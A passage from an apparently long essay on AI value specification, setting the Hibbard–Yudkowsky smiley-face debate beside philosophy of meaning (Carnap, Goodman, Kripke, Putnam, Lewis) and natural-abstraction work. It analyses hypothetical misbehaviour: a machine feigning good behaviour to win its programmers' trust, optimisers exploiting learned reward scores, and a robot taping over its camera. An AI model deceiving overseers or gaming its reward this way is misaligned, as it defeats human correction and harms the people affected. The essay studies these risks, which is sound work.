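| Training: 3 smiles | Smile | Smile |
| Training: 4 frowns, 2 cats, a boat and a car | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| New: 1 smile | Smile | Smile |
| New: 2 frowns, 2 cats, 2 galaxies and 2 nanofactories | Not a smile | Not a smile |
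| New: 2 molecular smiley-faces | Not a smile | Smile |

The two labellings, $C$ and $D$ in the earlier notation, agree on all eleven training pictures and on nine of the new ones. The training set gives no reason to prefer either, and a vast number of other labellings also fit it.

Yudkowsky's first version of the example, in his 2006 email, used dogs instead of frowns, so the machine could also have learned that any human face counts as a smile. Frowns rule that out, so choosing better examples does help. A molecular smiley-face labelled "not a smile" would also rule out the second labelling in the table. But somebody has to think of that example first, and Yudkowsky's point was that people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases that a powerful machine could create.

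The example proves that a machine *could* learn the wrong labelling, but not that it probably would. That depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Yudkowsky expected trouble because he thought that people's values lead them to reject the molecular smiley-face, and that the resulting category is "unnatural", with a boundary that depends on many complicated preferences. People don't notice they are using those preferences, so they think the boundary is obvious and expect any intelligent machine to find it. If he was right about the category, a learner that prefers simple rules would tend to draw a different boundary. But if human categories are easy to learn from the right data, the existence of another labelling matters much less.

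His other example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman who spent 15 years with severe brain damage while her family fought in court over whether to remove her feeding tube. Yudkowsky imagined training a machine to tell living people from dead ones using pictures from ancient Greece. However well it sorted the pictures, it couldn't work out from them whether ending Schiavo's life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that divided people over Schiavo wouldn't affect how anyone labeled the pictures.

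The Schiavo case poses a different problem from the molecular smiley-faces. Almost everyone gives the same verdict on the smiley-faces, and the only problem is that the training pictures don't convey it. People needed new moral arguments to reach a verdict on Schiavo, and they still disagreed. Hibbard's plan to reward agreement with the human consensus could work for the smiley-faces if someone asked about them in time, but it gives an AI nothing to learn from where there is no consensus. Hibbard acknowledged that there would be ambiguous cases.

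Pictures also contain little information about ethics. A machine that had read what the Greeks wrote about death, duty and medicine would have had more, though probably not enough to settle the case.

### A perfect concept of a smile

*Magical Categories* ends by arguing that a machine could do harm even if it learned exactly the concept its makers had in mind. Suppose Hibbard's machine counts as smiles exactly the facial expressions that he would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it is powerful enough, Yudkowsky wrote, it would rip off people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and make copies.

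| Case | "Smile" as the machine might learn it | "Smile" as Hibbard uses the word | What Hibbard wants more of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pleased programmer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A molecular smiley-face | Yes | No | No |
| A face wired into a smile | Yes | Yes | No |

(One could deny that a wired face is smiling. Then the last case could be a living person with electrodes in the facial muscles, or someone smiling at gunpoint.)

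Better training could correct the molecular smiley-face, because the machine has applied the word "smile" to something that isn't one. It can't correct the wired face, which does fit the word. The mistake there was choosing "smile" to specify happiness, and "creature with a heart" had the same fault. Smiles are a good sign of happiness as long as nobody has both the means and a reason to produce them in other ways.

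A commenter under the essay questioned its account of how the machine behaves while it is still weak. If the machine's goal is to get as many smiles as possible, the few it gets from pleased programmers are trivial compared with what it could get later by copying faces. Its main reason to behave well early on would then be to trick the programmers into trusting it. This scenario is worse than Yudkowsky's, because the machine might also learn to state the right verdicts when asked. But unlike his, it requires a machine that already plans for a time when it is much more powerful.

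Hibbard later conceded something close to the second claim. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he wrote that his 2001 proposal might cause AI systems to alter humans so that they express more happiness. He illustrated this with a drawing of a machine that gets its reward by performing brain surgery on a person instead of helping them. He didn't mention molecular faces there, and he could concede this without having been wrong about them, because a machine that recognises happy humans flawlessly could still have a reason to operate on them.

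His repair was to judge each future by the values people have now. Let $u_{\text{now}}$ be the values people have when the machine starts work, and $u_{\text{later}}$ the values they would have in some future $z$. A machine that maximises $u_{\text{later}}(z)$ can raise its score by changing people until they like $z$, but changing people's values doesn't help a machine that maximises $u_{\text{now}}(z)$. To calculate $u_{\text{now}}(z)$, the machine would build a model of each person as they are when it starts work, give that model a detailed simulation of $z$ as input, and use it to produce a score between 0 and 1.

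This removes the incentive for brain surgery. But the models now have to predict how real people would judge futures nobody has seen, which brings back the first problem. Hibbard was confident about this because he expected such a machine to predict people better than people can. He also wanted it to relearn human values periodically, since he thought it would be catastrophic for AI systems to run the world by outdated ones.

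### Faces without noses

When Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued in 2006, no program could produce a convincing photograph of a person who didn't exist. By 2022 programs did so routinely, and Katja Grace used this against Yudkowsky's view. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists what she saw as holes in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. Part of that argument is that human values are fragile, so a machine that learned all but one of them might create a worthless future. Grace replied that one could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face, but machines that learn to imitate faces don't generally leave out the nose.

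Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, responded: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human".

Readers then argued about what "maximally facelike" means. One of them pointed out that the usual face generators turn a list of random numbers into a picture. The numbers come from a bell curve, so setting them all to zero gives the most probable input, and the picture that results is a perfectly normal human face. Another replied that this was the wrong test. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a generator produces image $x$, and let $s(x)$ be the score that a separate network gives $x$ for being a face. Three procedures are then possible:

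- Sampling draws $x$ at random according to $p$. It gives typical faces, since that is what the generator learned to produce.
- Maximising $p$ gives the single most probable image. This needn't be a good example of anything. For essays, the same commenter noted, the most probable text would be a single word.
- Maximising $s$ gives whatever image the scoring network rates highest, however improbable it is.

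Suppose the network scores ordinary photographs of faces at 0.97 and a certain swirl of eyes and teeth at 0.99. A generator might produce the swirl once in a billion pictures, so sampling would almost never reveal the fault. A thorough enough search for the highest score would find the swirl every time. Grace's evidence is about sampling, but Soares was asking about search, because he expected a powerful AI system to look for the outcomes that score highest on its values.

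One of Grace's defenders replied that she had never claimed scoring networks could withstand such a search. He said the pictures were good evidence for her actual claim, that learned models of complicated things don't leave out anything important. He agreed that it is very hard to build a classifier that nobody can fool, but he doubted that alignment requires one.

Another defender suggested using the two kinds of model together. Image programs often do this, with a generator that keeps the picture realistic while a score pushes it towards what the user asked for. An AI system could plan the same way, choosing realistic futures that people would rate highly. The commenter who had asked for the maximum of $s$ accepted that this prevents nightmare images, but he thought it works for faces because faces are common in the training pictures. He predicted that it would be hard to get good faces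 from a generator trained on every kind of picture *except* faces. Many good futures would likewise be unlike anything in the past, so a system that stayed close to what is typical might miss them.

Nobody in this exchange reported training such a generator. Another participant predicted that the highest-scoring "face" would look at least as inhuman as the pictures from DeepDream, an earlier program that altered images to strengthen a recognition network's response. He said he hadn't tried it. Experiments on reward models have since measured what happens when a search optimizes a learned score too far.

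### Knowing what people value

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made a similar argument about values themselves in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He read the older writings of Yudkowsky and his colleagues as claiming it would be hard to specify a function that rates outcomes as people would. By 2023 anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, and get a sensible judgement of how good or bad it was. Barnett concluded that this part of the problem had turned out easier than those writings suggested. He didn't claim that alignment was solved, or that MIRI had expected AI systems never to understand people.

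Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the argument, which had always been about getting human values into an AI system's preferences, not its predictions. Soares and Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, agreed that Barnett had misunderstood the older position.

The texts give each side some support. In 2006 Yudkowsky had already granted that a superintelligence could tell the two kinds of face apart. But *Magical Categories* states that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he meant conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no set of training examples can fully mark out. Someone who read that in 2008 could fairly have expected machines to have more trouble with those boundaries than GPT-4 had. In the discussion of Grace's essay, one reader insisted that the problem had always been whether AI would care about human values, not whether it would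 learn them, and another answered that this had been much less obvious before deep learning.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Hibbard's 2001 plan was to have "relatively simple machines" learn what happiness looks like and then fix the result as the value of a far more intelligent machine. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against this plan, because the simple machine has to get the boundary of the concept right before anything intelligent is available to help. Language models changed this order, since they could discuss happiness sensibly long before they could do anything like taking over a galaxy. People could therefore, in principle, use a system that already has the concept of happiness to define a later system's goal.

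A system that has learned the concept of happiness would still need to have it as its goal. A chatbot may be able to explain why a wired face isn't a happy one, but this doesn't establish that it chooses its own actions by what makes people happy. If another system takes the chatbot's ratings as its goal, the ratings have to stay accurate even when that system searches millions of plans for the one rated highest. GPT-4's answers are good evidence that it has learned the concept and weaker evidence that it acts on it, but they don't test whether its ratings would stay accurate in such a search.

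Hibbard wanted to use the recogniser as the machine's values, so the objection that a machine might know what people value and not care applies poorly to his plan. If this works, the machine cares about exactly what the recogniser reports. The plan then depends on whether people would want the option that the recogniser scores highest, and Grace's faces are least useful for answering that question.

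### Asking a language model about the smiley-faces

In 2024, sixteen years after the essay, a critic gave a language model Yudkowsky's example, and it correctly rejected the molecular smiley-faces. He took this as evidence that "simple little words" can convey the meaning that Yudkowsky thought they couldn't. He and another reader also brought up chess. Yudkowsky had mocked the idea of building a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing games, and by 2024 the leading chess program, Stockfish, used a neural network to evaluate positions.

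A defender of Yudkowsky replied that his view predicted the model's answer, because training had rewarded the model for answers that people rate highly, and people rate this answer highly. The critic's supporters responded that to learn what people rate highly, the model must first have learned that people reject the smiley-faces, which was the boundary that the essay had presented as so hard to convey. They also said the defender was assuming that language models try to obtain high ratings, when training might simply have given them habits that earned high ratings in the past. By the end, even someone arguing for Yudkowsky said that a system's inability to work out what people would approve of is a failure of capability, not alignment. Hibbard had said much the same in 2006, when he called the smiley-face scenario a failure of intelligence.

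The question was a poor test of how a machine treats cases that nobody has met. Language models learn from internet text, where people had been discussing molecular smiley-faces for years, so the model had very probably read that they are the wrong answer. The smiley-face was a counterfactual case missing from the training set in 2006, but it had become a well-known, labelled example by 2024. In the informal trial, Claude Fable 5 mistook Diogenes' chicken for a human, which suggests that a model can misclassify a case when the description is unfamiliar.

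A modern version of Hibbard's machine could use a language model as its recogniser to rate each plan by how happy people would be. The model would almost certainly give a low rating to any plan that mentioned tiling the galaxy with smiley-faces. But the machine would select the highest-rated plan, so if leaving out what happens to the people can raise a plan's rating, the search will favour descriptions that leave it out.

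## What settles the verdict on a case nobody has met

Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a machine would learn that a molecular smiley-face isn't a happy person, but both assumed it isn't. Other cases are harder, such as whether a drug that keeps someone permanently content makes that person happy. People who disagree about this usually think one side is right, but it is not clear what could make that side right.

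In the notation used earlier, the question is what fixes $C(x)$ when $x$ lies outside $A$. If $C(x)$ depends on what people would say about the case, a machine can find it out by questioning or modelling them. If it depends on a fact about the world that people don't know yet, the machine has to study the world, and it may end up correcting the people who built it. If $C(x)$ has no value until people decide, the machine has nothing to find out and can only leave the decision to them.

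### Karl and the robot

Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, argued that a speaker's dispositions settle whether a word applies to a case nobody has met. He was replying to Quine, who accepted that a linguist can discover which things a person applies a word to, but doubted that there is any further fact about the word's intension. Carnap imagined two linguists who study German by observing a speaker, Karl. They agree about every animal that Karl calls a "Pferd", but one translates the word as "horse" and the other as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, nothing Karl says about an actual animal can show which translation is right. On Quine's view, as Carnap understood it, the linguists can choose either. Carnap answered that they should describe a unicorn to Karl, or show him a picture, and ask whether he would call it a "Pferd".

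The linguists may ask about anything they can describe without contradiction, even if the laws of nature rule it out. A word's intension for Karl is then, roughly, the general condition a thing must meet for him to be willing to apply the word to it. Karl won't always have an answer. He can easily say which living animals are human, but he may not know what to call a creature halfway between a man and a lion. Carnap thought this hardly bothers Karl because such cases have little practical importance for him. They would matter a great deal if a machine that could produce such creatures had instructions to protect humans.

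Carnap then replaced Karl with a robot. It has one input for looking at objects, another for reading descriptions and a third for the word in question, and it can answer yes, answer no or abstain. An investigator can question the robot as the linguists questioned Karl, but someone with the robot's blueprint can also calculate its answers. Carnap considered this method more powerful, because it could produce a general condition and not just a list of replies. The method also works for impossible things, as long as the robot only reads about them. The investigator can't suppose that the robot is looking at liquid iron at 60°F, because the calculation relies on the law that iron is solid at that temperature, without which the robot's own cogwheels might melt. But the investigator can suppose that the robot is reading a punched card that describes such iron, because the card's existence involves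 no contradiction.

In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Allen replaces Carnap's robot with a language model. The model receives a definition of a concept and a description of an individual, and answers whether the concept applies. Allen acknowledges that the method depends on trusting the model to capture what the definition means, and suggests checking its answers against a database of known facts. That check covers only actual cases, but Carnap was interested in possible ones.

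Carnap's two investigations suggest a way to test a value specification. People answer questions about possible cases, which gives $C$, the system answers the same questions, which gives $D$, and the two sets of answers are then compared. But somebody has to think of the questions. Engineers know every weight in a trained network, so they have its blueprint, but they generally can't derive from it the kind of condition Carnap wanted, so in practice they have to ask about one case at a time.

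Karl's verdict can also depend on how someone presents the case, as with Diogenes' chicken. If he would give one verdict on seeing the chicken and another on reading a description of it as a small pale fellow, there is no single fact about what he would say, and somebody has to choose which presentation counts.

### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954) questioned the step from known examples to new ones. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is some evidence that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that all the men there are. Goodman asked what makes the difference and invented the word "grue" to show how hard the question is.

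Suppose we call something grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2040, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. A gemologist has examined thousands of emeralds, all of them green and therefore also grue. These observations seem to support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green", but the grue hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined in 2041 will be blue.

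(The two words aren't strictly coextensive. An emerald that stays in the ground until 2041 may well be green today, and then it isn't grue. They agree on every emerald that anyone has examined, which is all that the gemologist has to go on.)

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that rejecting "grue" because its definition mentions a date assumes a language that already contains "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" cover blue things examined before the date and green things not examined before it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "examined before 2040 and grue, or not examined before 2040 and bleen". For this speaker, the definition of "green" is the one that mentions a date. The two languages are symmetrical, so nothing in their grammar or meaning shows which words are fit for making predictions.

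Goodman's solution was that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning they have used it in many more past predictions. Howard Kahane (1965), in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, argues that this solution fails. Even if it works for people, it describes their habits, which a machine may not share. A network trained on the gemologist's photographs has no history of making predictions with the word "green".

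Predictions that use entrenched words can also fail. Chemists had long classed xenon as inert, and every sample they tested had failed to react, until Neil Bartlett got it to react with platinum hexafluoride on 23 March 1962. A prediction that xenon would be inert in every test before that date and reactive in some tests afterwards would have been right, but xenon reacted because Bartlett used a chemical that nobody had tried, not because of the date.

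Carnap's method can rule out "grue" as what Karl means by "green", because a linguist can ask him whether he would call a blue emerald dug up in 2041 "green", and he will say no. A set of training pictures doesn't include that answer, so grue is a serious difficulty for learning from examples alone. Objecting to Carnap's appeal to dispositions requires a different argument.

### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic claims that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so she should have answered 5. All her past answers fit both addition and quus.

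| Question | Addition | Quaddition | Someone who never carries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 19 + 19 | 38 | 38 | 28 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 | 115 |

The sceptic assumes that she has forgotten nothing and knows everything about her past behaviour and her own mind. He asks which of those facts makes it true that she meant addition. If she cites a rule she learned at school, he can reinterpret its words in the same way.

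Carnap would presumably answer that a person meant addition because she would have said 125 if someone had asked her for 68 + 57. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives Kripke's three objections to this answer. People's dispositions are finite, and they include dispositions to make mistakes. Dispositions also concern what a person *will* answer, while meaning is supposed to determine what she *should* answer.

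The finiteness objection uses numbers so long that a person would die before she finished reading them. She has no disposition to add those numbers, so the sceptic can redefine "quus" to differ from "plus" only for them. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass would still be the same kind of thing if it were on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could handle those numbers would need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes from this that she has the potential to be world champion.

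The objection about mistakes matters more for values. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer that 19 + 19 is 28. If her dispositions settle what she means, she has made no mistake and has correctly calculated some other function. Jared Warren's defence of dispositions counts only the answers she would give in normal conditions, when she is clear-headed and nothing interferes with her thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether anyone can specify those conditions well enough to exclude every rival function without already assuming that she means addition.

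A specification such as "do what people would approve of" has the same trouble. People approve of things when they are exhausted, drugged or deceived, and a machine could arrange any of these. Counting only clear-headed approval rules out the use of drugs, but many clear-headed Athenians approved of slavery. If their dispositions settled what they meant by "just", they were right to call slavery just in their own sense of the word. Most people would say they were wrong, and anyone who says so needs a standard other than what the Athenians would have said.

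Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and looked for a way to live with the sceptic's argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the result is that members of a community can properly say that someone means green by "green" if they see that her use agrees with theirs in enough cases. Hibbard's plan to reward a machine for agreeing with people is similar. It works for 68 + 57 because everyone gives the same answer, but it provides no standard for judging the whole community.

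### Water, cats and jade

Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that what certain words apply to depends partly on facts about the world that speakers may not know. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on Earth could have told the two liquids apart, and an English speaker shown a glass of XYZ would have called it water. If speakers' dispositions settled what the word applied to, the speaker would have been right. Putnam thought the speaker would have been wrong, because "water" meant the same kind of stuff as the samples in Earth's lakes, and those samples were H2O whether or not anyone knew it. Kripke made similar claims about gold.

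Carnap, whose robot and linguists worked only with observable properties, had discussed the same chemistry. He concluded that chemists had gradually chosen to treat the molecular formula as the definition of water, and that this made their language more precise. On his account, the people of 1750 had a vaguer word than modern chemists, while on Putnam's they had the same word but didn't yet know everything about what it referred to.

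In *It Ain't Necessarily So* (1962), Putnam imagines scientists discovering that all cats have always been robots controlled from Mars. He thought people should conclude that cats aren't animals, rather than that cats never existed. But the history of the samples matters. If real animals had lived in people's houses until fifty years ago, when Martians replaced them with robots, it would be more natural to call the robots fake cats.

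Karl would probably refuse to call a robot a cat if a linguist described one to him, but he might answer differently if the linguist first asked him to suppose that every cat he had ever met was a robot. Frank Jackson develops an account along these lines in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). Speakers' dispositions still matter on this account, but each question has to describe the actual samples as well as the new case. Carnap's interviews can therefore still work for the robot cats if the interviewer asks more complicated questions.

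If value words worked like "water", anyone writing a specification could point at some happy lives and tell a machine to promote whatever those lives have in common. They wouldn't need to foresee the molecular smiley-faces, just as nobody in 1750 needed to foresee XYZ.

Samples can settle a new case only if they share one underlying nature. Putnam noted that people apply "jade" to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Weeds have nothing in common except that gardeners don't want them. Things can also be grouped in more than one way. Someone who wants to predict body shape would group dolphins with sharks, while someone who wants to predict how animals feed their young would group them with cows.

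### Natural properties and natural abstractions

In 1983 Lewis proposed a more general way for the world to help determine what a word refers to. He argued that some properties are more natural than others, and that a word refers to the most natural property that fits how people use it. Green is more natural than grue, and addition is more natural than quaddition, which is "worse by a disjunction" because it follows one rule for small numbers and another for large ones. Lewis already needed naturalness for his account of the laws of nature, so he didn't invent it just to answer Kripke.

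The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections to relying on naturalness. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both the properties in physical laws and the functions in arithmetic. People also seem to know what they mean by "plus" without first working out which function is most natural. Values raise a further difficulty, because people may want something disjunctive. Many parents, for example, want to treat their children equally except when one of them is ill. A learner that always prefers the more natural rule will tend to miss such exceptions if its examples include no sick child.

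The AI safety researcher John Wentworth applied a similar idea to learning. His natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), is that many different kinds of mind would learn roughly the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. A gas has an enormous number of molecules, but someone at a distance needs only a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, to predict nearly everything about it that affects them. Any efficient learner would therefore find those quantities useful.

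Wentworth and David Lorell proved a result of this kind in *Natural Latents* (2025). Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two sets of observations, and let $\Lambda$ be a latent, which is a variable in an agent's model that the agent doesn't observe directly. A natural latent satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows $\Lambda$, one set of observations gives no further information about the other, so $P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda)$.
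- Redundancy: either set alone gives as much information about $\Lambda$ as both together, so $P(\lambda \mid x_1, x_2) = P(\lambda \mid x_1) = P(\lambda \mid x_2)$.

The chance that a bent coin lands heads comes close to satisfying both conditions if $X_1$ is ten thousand tosses and $X_2$ is the next ten thousand. Either batch is enough to estimate the chance quite precisely, and someone who already knows the chance gets no help from the first batch in predicting the second.

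An exact case shows why such variables carry over from one mind to another. Suppose Alice can calculate her latent $\Lambda_A$ from either set of observations, so that $\Lambda_A = f(X_1) = g(X_2)$. Bob makes the same predictions about the observations but uses a different latent, $\Lambda_B$, which satisfies mediation, so the two sets are independent given $\Lambda_B$. Then $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are also independent given $\Lambda_B$. Both equal $\Lambda_A$, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So $\Lambda_B$ determines $\Lambda_A$, and Bob can translate Alice's concept into his own terms. The general theorem allows the conditions to hold only approximately.

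Lewis held that physics aims to discover the perfectly natural properties, and that how natural any other property is depends on how people can define it from those. A chair's naturalness is hard to work out this way, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's two conditions refer only to an agent's own predictions. But their theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, and its errors are averages over what Alice and Bob expect to observe. Two concepts could match almost perfectly on average and still disagree about something that almost never happens, which an optimiser may be able to bring about.

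In ordinary life, happiness is plausibly close to being a natural latent, since a person's face, voice and diary all give evidence of it. A machine that wires people's faces into smiles destroys the relationship between the face and the diary. The old predictions about faces then fail, and the theorem doesn't determine what "happiness" should mean in the new situation.

### Whether "good" is like "water"

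Some philosophers think moral words refer the way "water" does. Richard Boyd argued in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) that "good" refers to a cluster of things that satisfy human needs and tend to support one another, such as friendship, health and control over one's life. People can be wrong about what belongs in the cluster and can learn more about it, as chemists did about water.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. On Earth, they supposed, people's use of "good" and "right" tracks which actions have the best consequences. On Moral Twin Earth, people use the same words to guide their choices and to praise and blame one another, but their use tracks certain duties instead. Most people feel that an Earthling and a Twin Earthling who argued about whether a lie was right would be disagreeing. If "right" worked like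 "water", they would only be using one word for two things, as with H2O and XYZ. So if that feeling is correct, the property that the samples share doesn't settle what "right" means.

The argument relies on an intuition that Boyd's defenders can reject. It is also weaker against narrower words. Severe pain, for example, may well have an underlying nature that scientists could discover, and a machine could then learn more than its makers knew about which animals feel it. "Fair" and "enough" are less likely to refer to something with such a nature. If a specification uses all three terms, its verdicts on new cases may depend partly on the world and partly on people.

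### Land, aircraft and open texture

Friedrich Waismann's essay *Verifiability* (1945) argued that some verdicts don't exist yet. He imagined a creature that looks like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or that comes back to life when ordinary cats would stay dead. Waismann thought that nobody has rules for deciding whether such a creature is a cat, and that no definition could provide for all such cases. He called this open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. People can make a vague word more exact by adding rules, but however many they add, something unforeseen can still turn up. Carnap was more optimistic and expected explicit rules to shrink the range of undecided cases as science advanced.

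An old legal doctrine, for example, held that whoever owned a piece of land also owned the space above it, all the way up. This had few consequences until aircraft arrived. Read literally, the doctrine then made each flight a trespass against every landowner whose land it crossed.

Kaj Sotala, who has written about how AI systems might form concepts, uses this case to argue that people revise a concept by asking what it is for. He guesses the reasoning was roughly that a plane high overhead does the landowner no harm, and that air travel would be impossible if pilots needed permission from everyone below. He contrasts this with a child who discovers that a tall glass can hold less than a wide one. The child also has to split one concept into two, but hardly anything the child cares about depends on the old concept, so the change causes no crisis.

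A court case supports Sotala's guess. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), a chicken farmer complained that military planes were passing 83 feet above his land, and that frightened chickens were killing themselves by flying into the walls. The Supreme Court wrote that the old doctrine "has no place in the modern world", but it found for the farmer because flights that low and frequent interfered directly with his use of the land.

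The purpose of ownership helped to decide the extreme cases, but it didn't fix an exact height where a landowner's rights end. People also weighed the purposes differently, and Sotala notes that some landowners probably cared more about controlling everything above their land than about other people's convenience. George Wilson, a philosopher who responded to Kripke, holds that what people mean by a word "gets settled only over the course of time". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that this doesn't answer the sceptic, who can presumably ask what each decision meant.

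If a case is undecided, $C(x)$ has no value, so there is no regret to calculate. Carnap's robot could abstain on such a case, but a reward model returns a number for every input. If the number is high, an optimiser will act on it before anyone has decided the case, and its action may make some of the possible decisions pointless.

### Dogs, wolves and the order of cases

Armstrong's 2023 essay *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* describes how a concept grows as people encounter new things. $L$ is a list of examples, and $E$ is the environment, which contains the things people expect to encounter. $N_E(L)$ is the set of things in $E$ to which the examples naturally extend. The distinction is then a test that returns 1 for members of $N_E(L)$ and 0 for everything else in $E$.

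Many procedures can produce the same table of answers for the things in $E$. Considered only as that table, they are one distinction, but they can give different answers in a larger environment. Someone who grew up with only small black dogs could sort things by asking "is it a dog?" or "is it small and black?", and these two procedures disagree about white poodles and small black rocks. Armstrong thinks neural networks typically fail in new surroundings because they extend the distinction they learned, when people wanted them to extend the examples.

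He gives other cases. The weight of a factory's output is a good way to tell productive nail factories from unproductive ones, until the managers have to maximise it and start making heavier nails. Having a Y chromosome is a serviceable test for whether a human is male. As a definition, it would imply that nobody before the twentieth century knew what maleness was, and that no cockerel is male, since birds have no Y chromosomes. A follower of Putnam might have picked the Y chromosome as the underlying nature of maleness, by analogy with H2O as the underlying nature of water. Biologists who want a definition that covers birds refer to the size of the sex cells, so even a search for underlying natures can stop too soon.

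The essay's result about order concerns growth in stages. Let $E_2$ contain small black dogs, wolves and Saint Bernards, and let the larger $E_3$ contain every kind of animal. Someone who goes straight from the original examples to $E_3$ arrives at the usual concept of a dog. Someone who stops at $E_2$ and counts wolves as dogs may arrive at a category of "dog-wolves". Someone else may stop at $E_2$, decide that Saint Bernards aren't dogs, and end up with only small dogs. In general,

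$$N_{E_3}(N_{E_2}(L)) \neq N_{E_3}(L).$$

A toy rule shows how this can happen. Suppose every animal has a position on a line, the known dogs are at 0, and people accept an animal as a dog if it is within 2 of one they have already accepted. If they meet animals at 2 and 4 on the same day and compare both with the known dogs, they accept only the first. But if they accept the animal at 2 and meet the one at 4 a year later, they accept that too, because it is within 2 of their latest dog, and they could later accept an animal at 6 for the same reason.

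People could prevent this drift by always going back to the original examples, but they would then have to throw away every decision made since, including good ones. People who have widened their idea of who counts as a person, one group at a time, don't usually want to start again from the first list. Anyone who controls the order of the cases also has some control over where the concept ends up. A machine that submits its plans for approval one by one might have that control without its makers noticing.

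A commenter on the essay suggested that when someone points at a dog in the street, a child learns both that this is a dog and that the other things in view are not, so what an example teaches depends on its surroundings. Armstrong adds that nobody learns "dog" from examples of dogs alone. A child already knows that animals move, change their posture and remain the same animal from one day to the next, and this limits how the child can extend the new concept. Armstrong hopes to give machines the same kind of help, an approach known as concept extrapolation.

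His account assumes that the examples have a natural extension, though he allows that there could be several candidates. It explains well how a distinction and a definition can differ, but not what makes one extension the natural one. That explanation has to come from Lewis, Wentworth or somebody else.

### Equal sides and equal angles

Two definitions can also agree about every possible case and still differ. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" have the same intension, even though one is about lengths and the other about angles. Philosophers call such distinctions hyperintensional because they are finer than differences in intension. In an everyday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), people are more likely to expect success when told they have a 40 per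 cent chance of succeeding than when told they have a 60 per cent chance of failing.

Such differences don't affect what an ideal optimiser chooses from a fixed set of options, but they can affect what a real system chooses. A system that measures sides relies on a ruler, and one that measures angles relies on a protractor, so different faults would mislead them. A system with limited time to calculate may also fail to work out that two of its formulas are equivalent, just as a mathematician can know the basic rules of arithmetic without knowing everything that follows from them.

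The difference also matters if someone later extends the definition. Suppose a system has learned to prefer equilateral triangles. No test on triangles can reveal whether it stored the rule as "all sides equal" or "all angles equal". If it later has to judge four-sided figures, the first rule will accept a leaning rhombus and the second will accept a long thin rectangle.

Something similar can happen when an agent replaces its model of the world. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In Sotala's example, an AI system's makers tell it to stay in a box, and it then learns quantum mechanics, in which an object need not have an exact location. The system could have stored the instruction as "no part of you is outside the box" or as "anyone who looks for you will find you in the box". These conditions agree in every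 state that a classical model can represent. In a quantum model, an object inside an ordinary box usually has a minute chance of being found partly outside it. The first condition then fails whatever the system does, so it no longer gives the system a reason to stay, while the second still holds for all practical purposes.

The two instructions agreed on everything the system could represent, until it learned to represent more. They were never equivalent in the way the two descriptions of the triangle are, but nobody could have told the difference using only the old model.

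Sotala points out that physicists who learn quantum mechanics don't start jumping out of sixth-floor windows. He thinks this is partly because their rewards remain tied to experiences such as hunger and pain, which a new theory doesn't alter. That may be true of physicists, but tying reward to experience is risky in a machine. If a cleaning robot's reward depends on what its camera shows, its goal will stay the same when its theory of physics changes, but it will still tape over the lens to get the reward.

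Wentworth and Lorell's theorem offers a different kind of stability, at least for ordinary objects. A chair's position is close to being a natural latent, because looking at the chair from either side gives almost the same information about where it is. Classical and quantum physics make nearly identical predictions about chairs, so a system that switches from one theory to the other should be able to find the chair again. It is less clear what the system would look for if its old goal had been to keep things fair.

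## Mathematical results on fit and search

The mathematical work assumes that every case has a right verdict or a true value, because regret cannot be calculated for undecided cases. Under this assumption, a definition's success on known cases has very different implications for new cases depending on whether they arise by chance or an optimiser searches for them.

### Counting the definitions that fit

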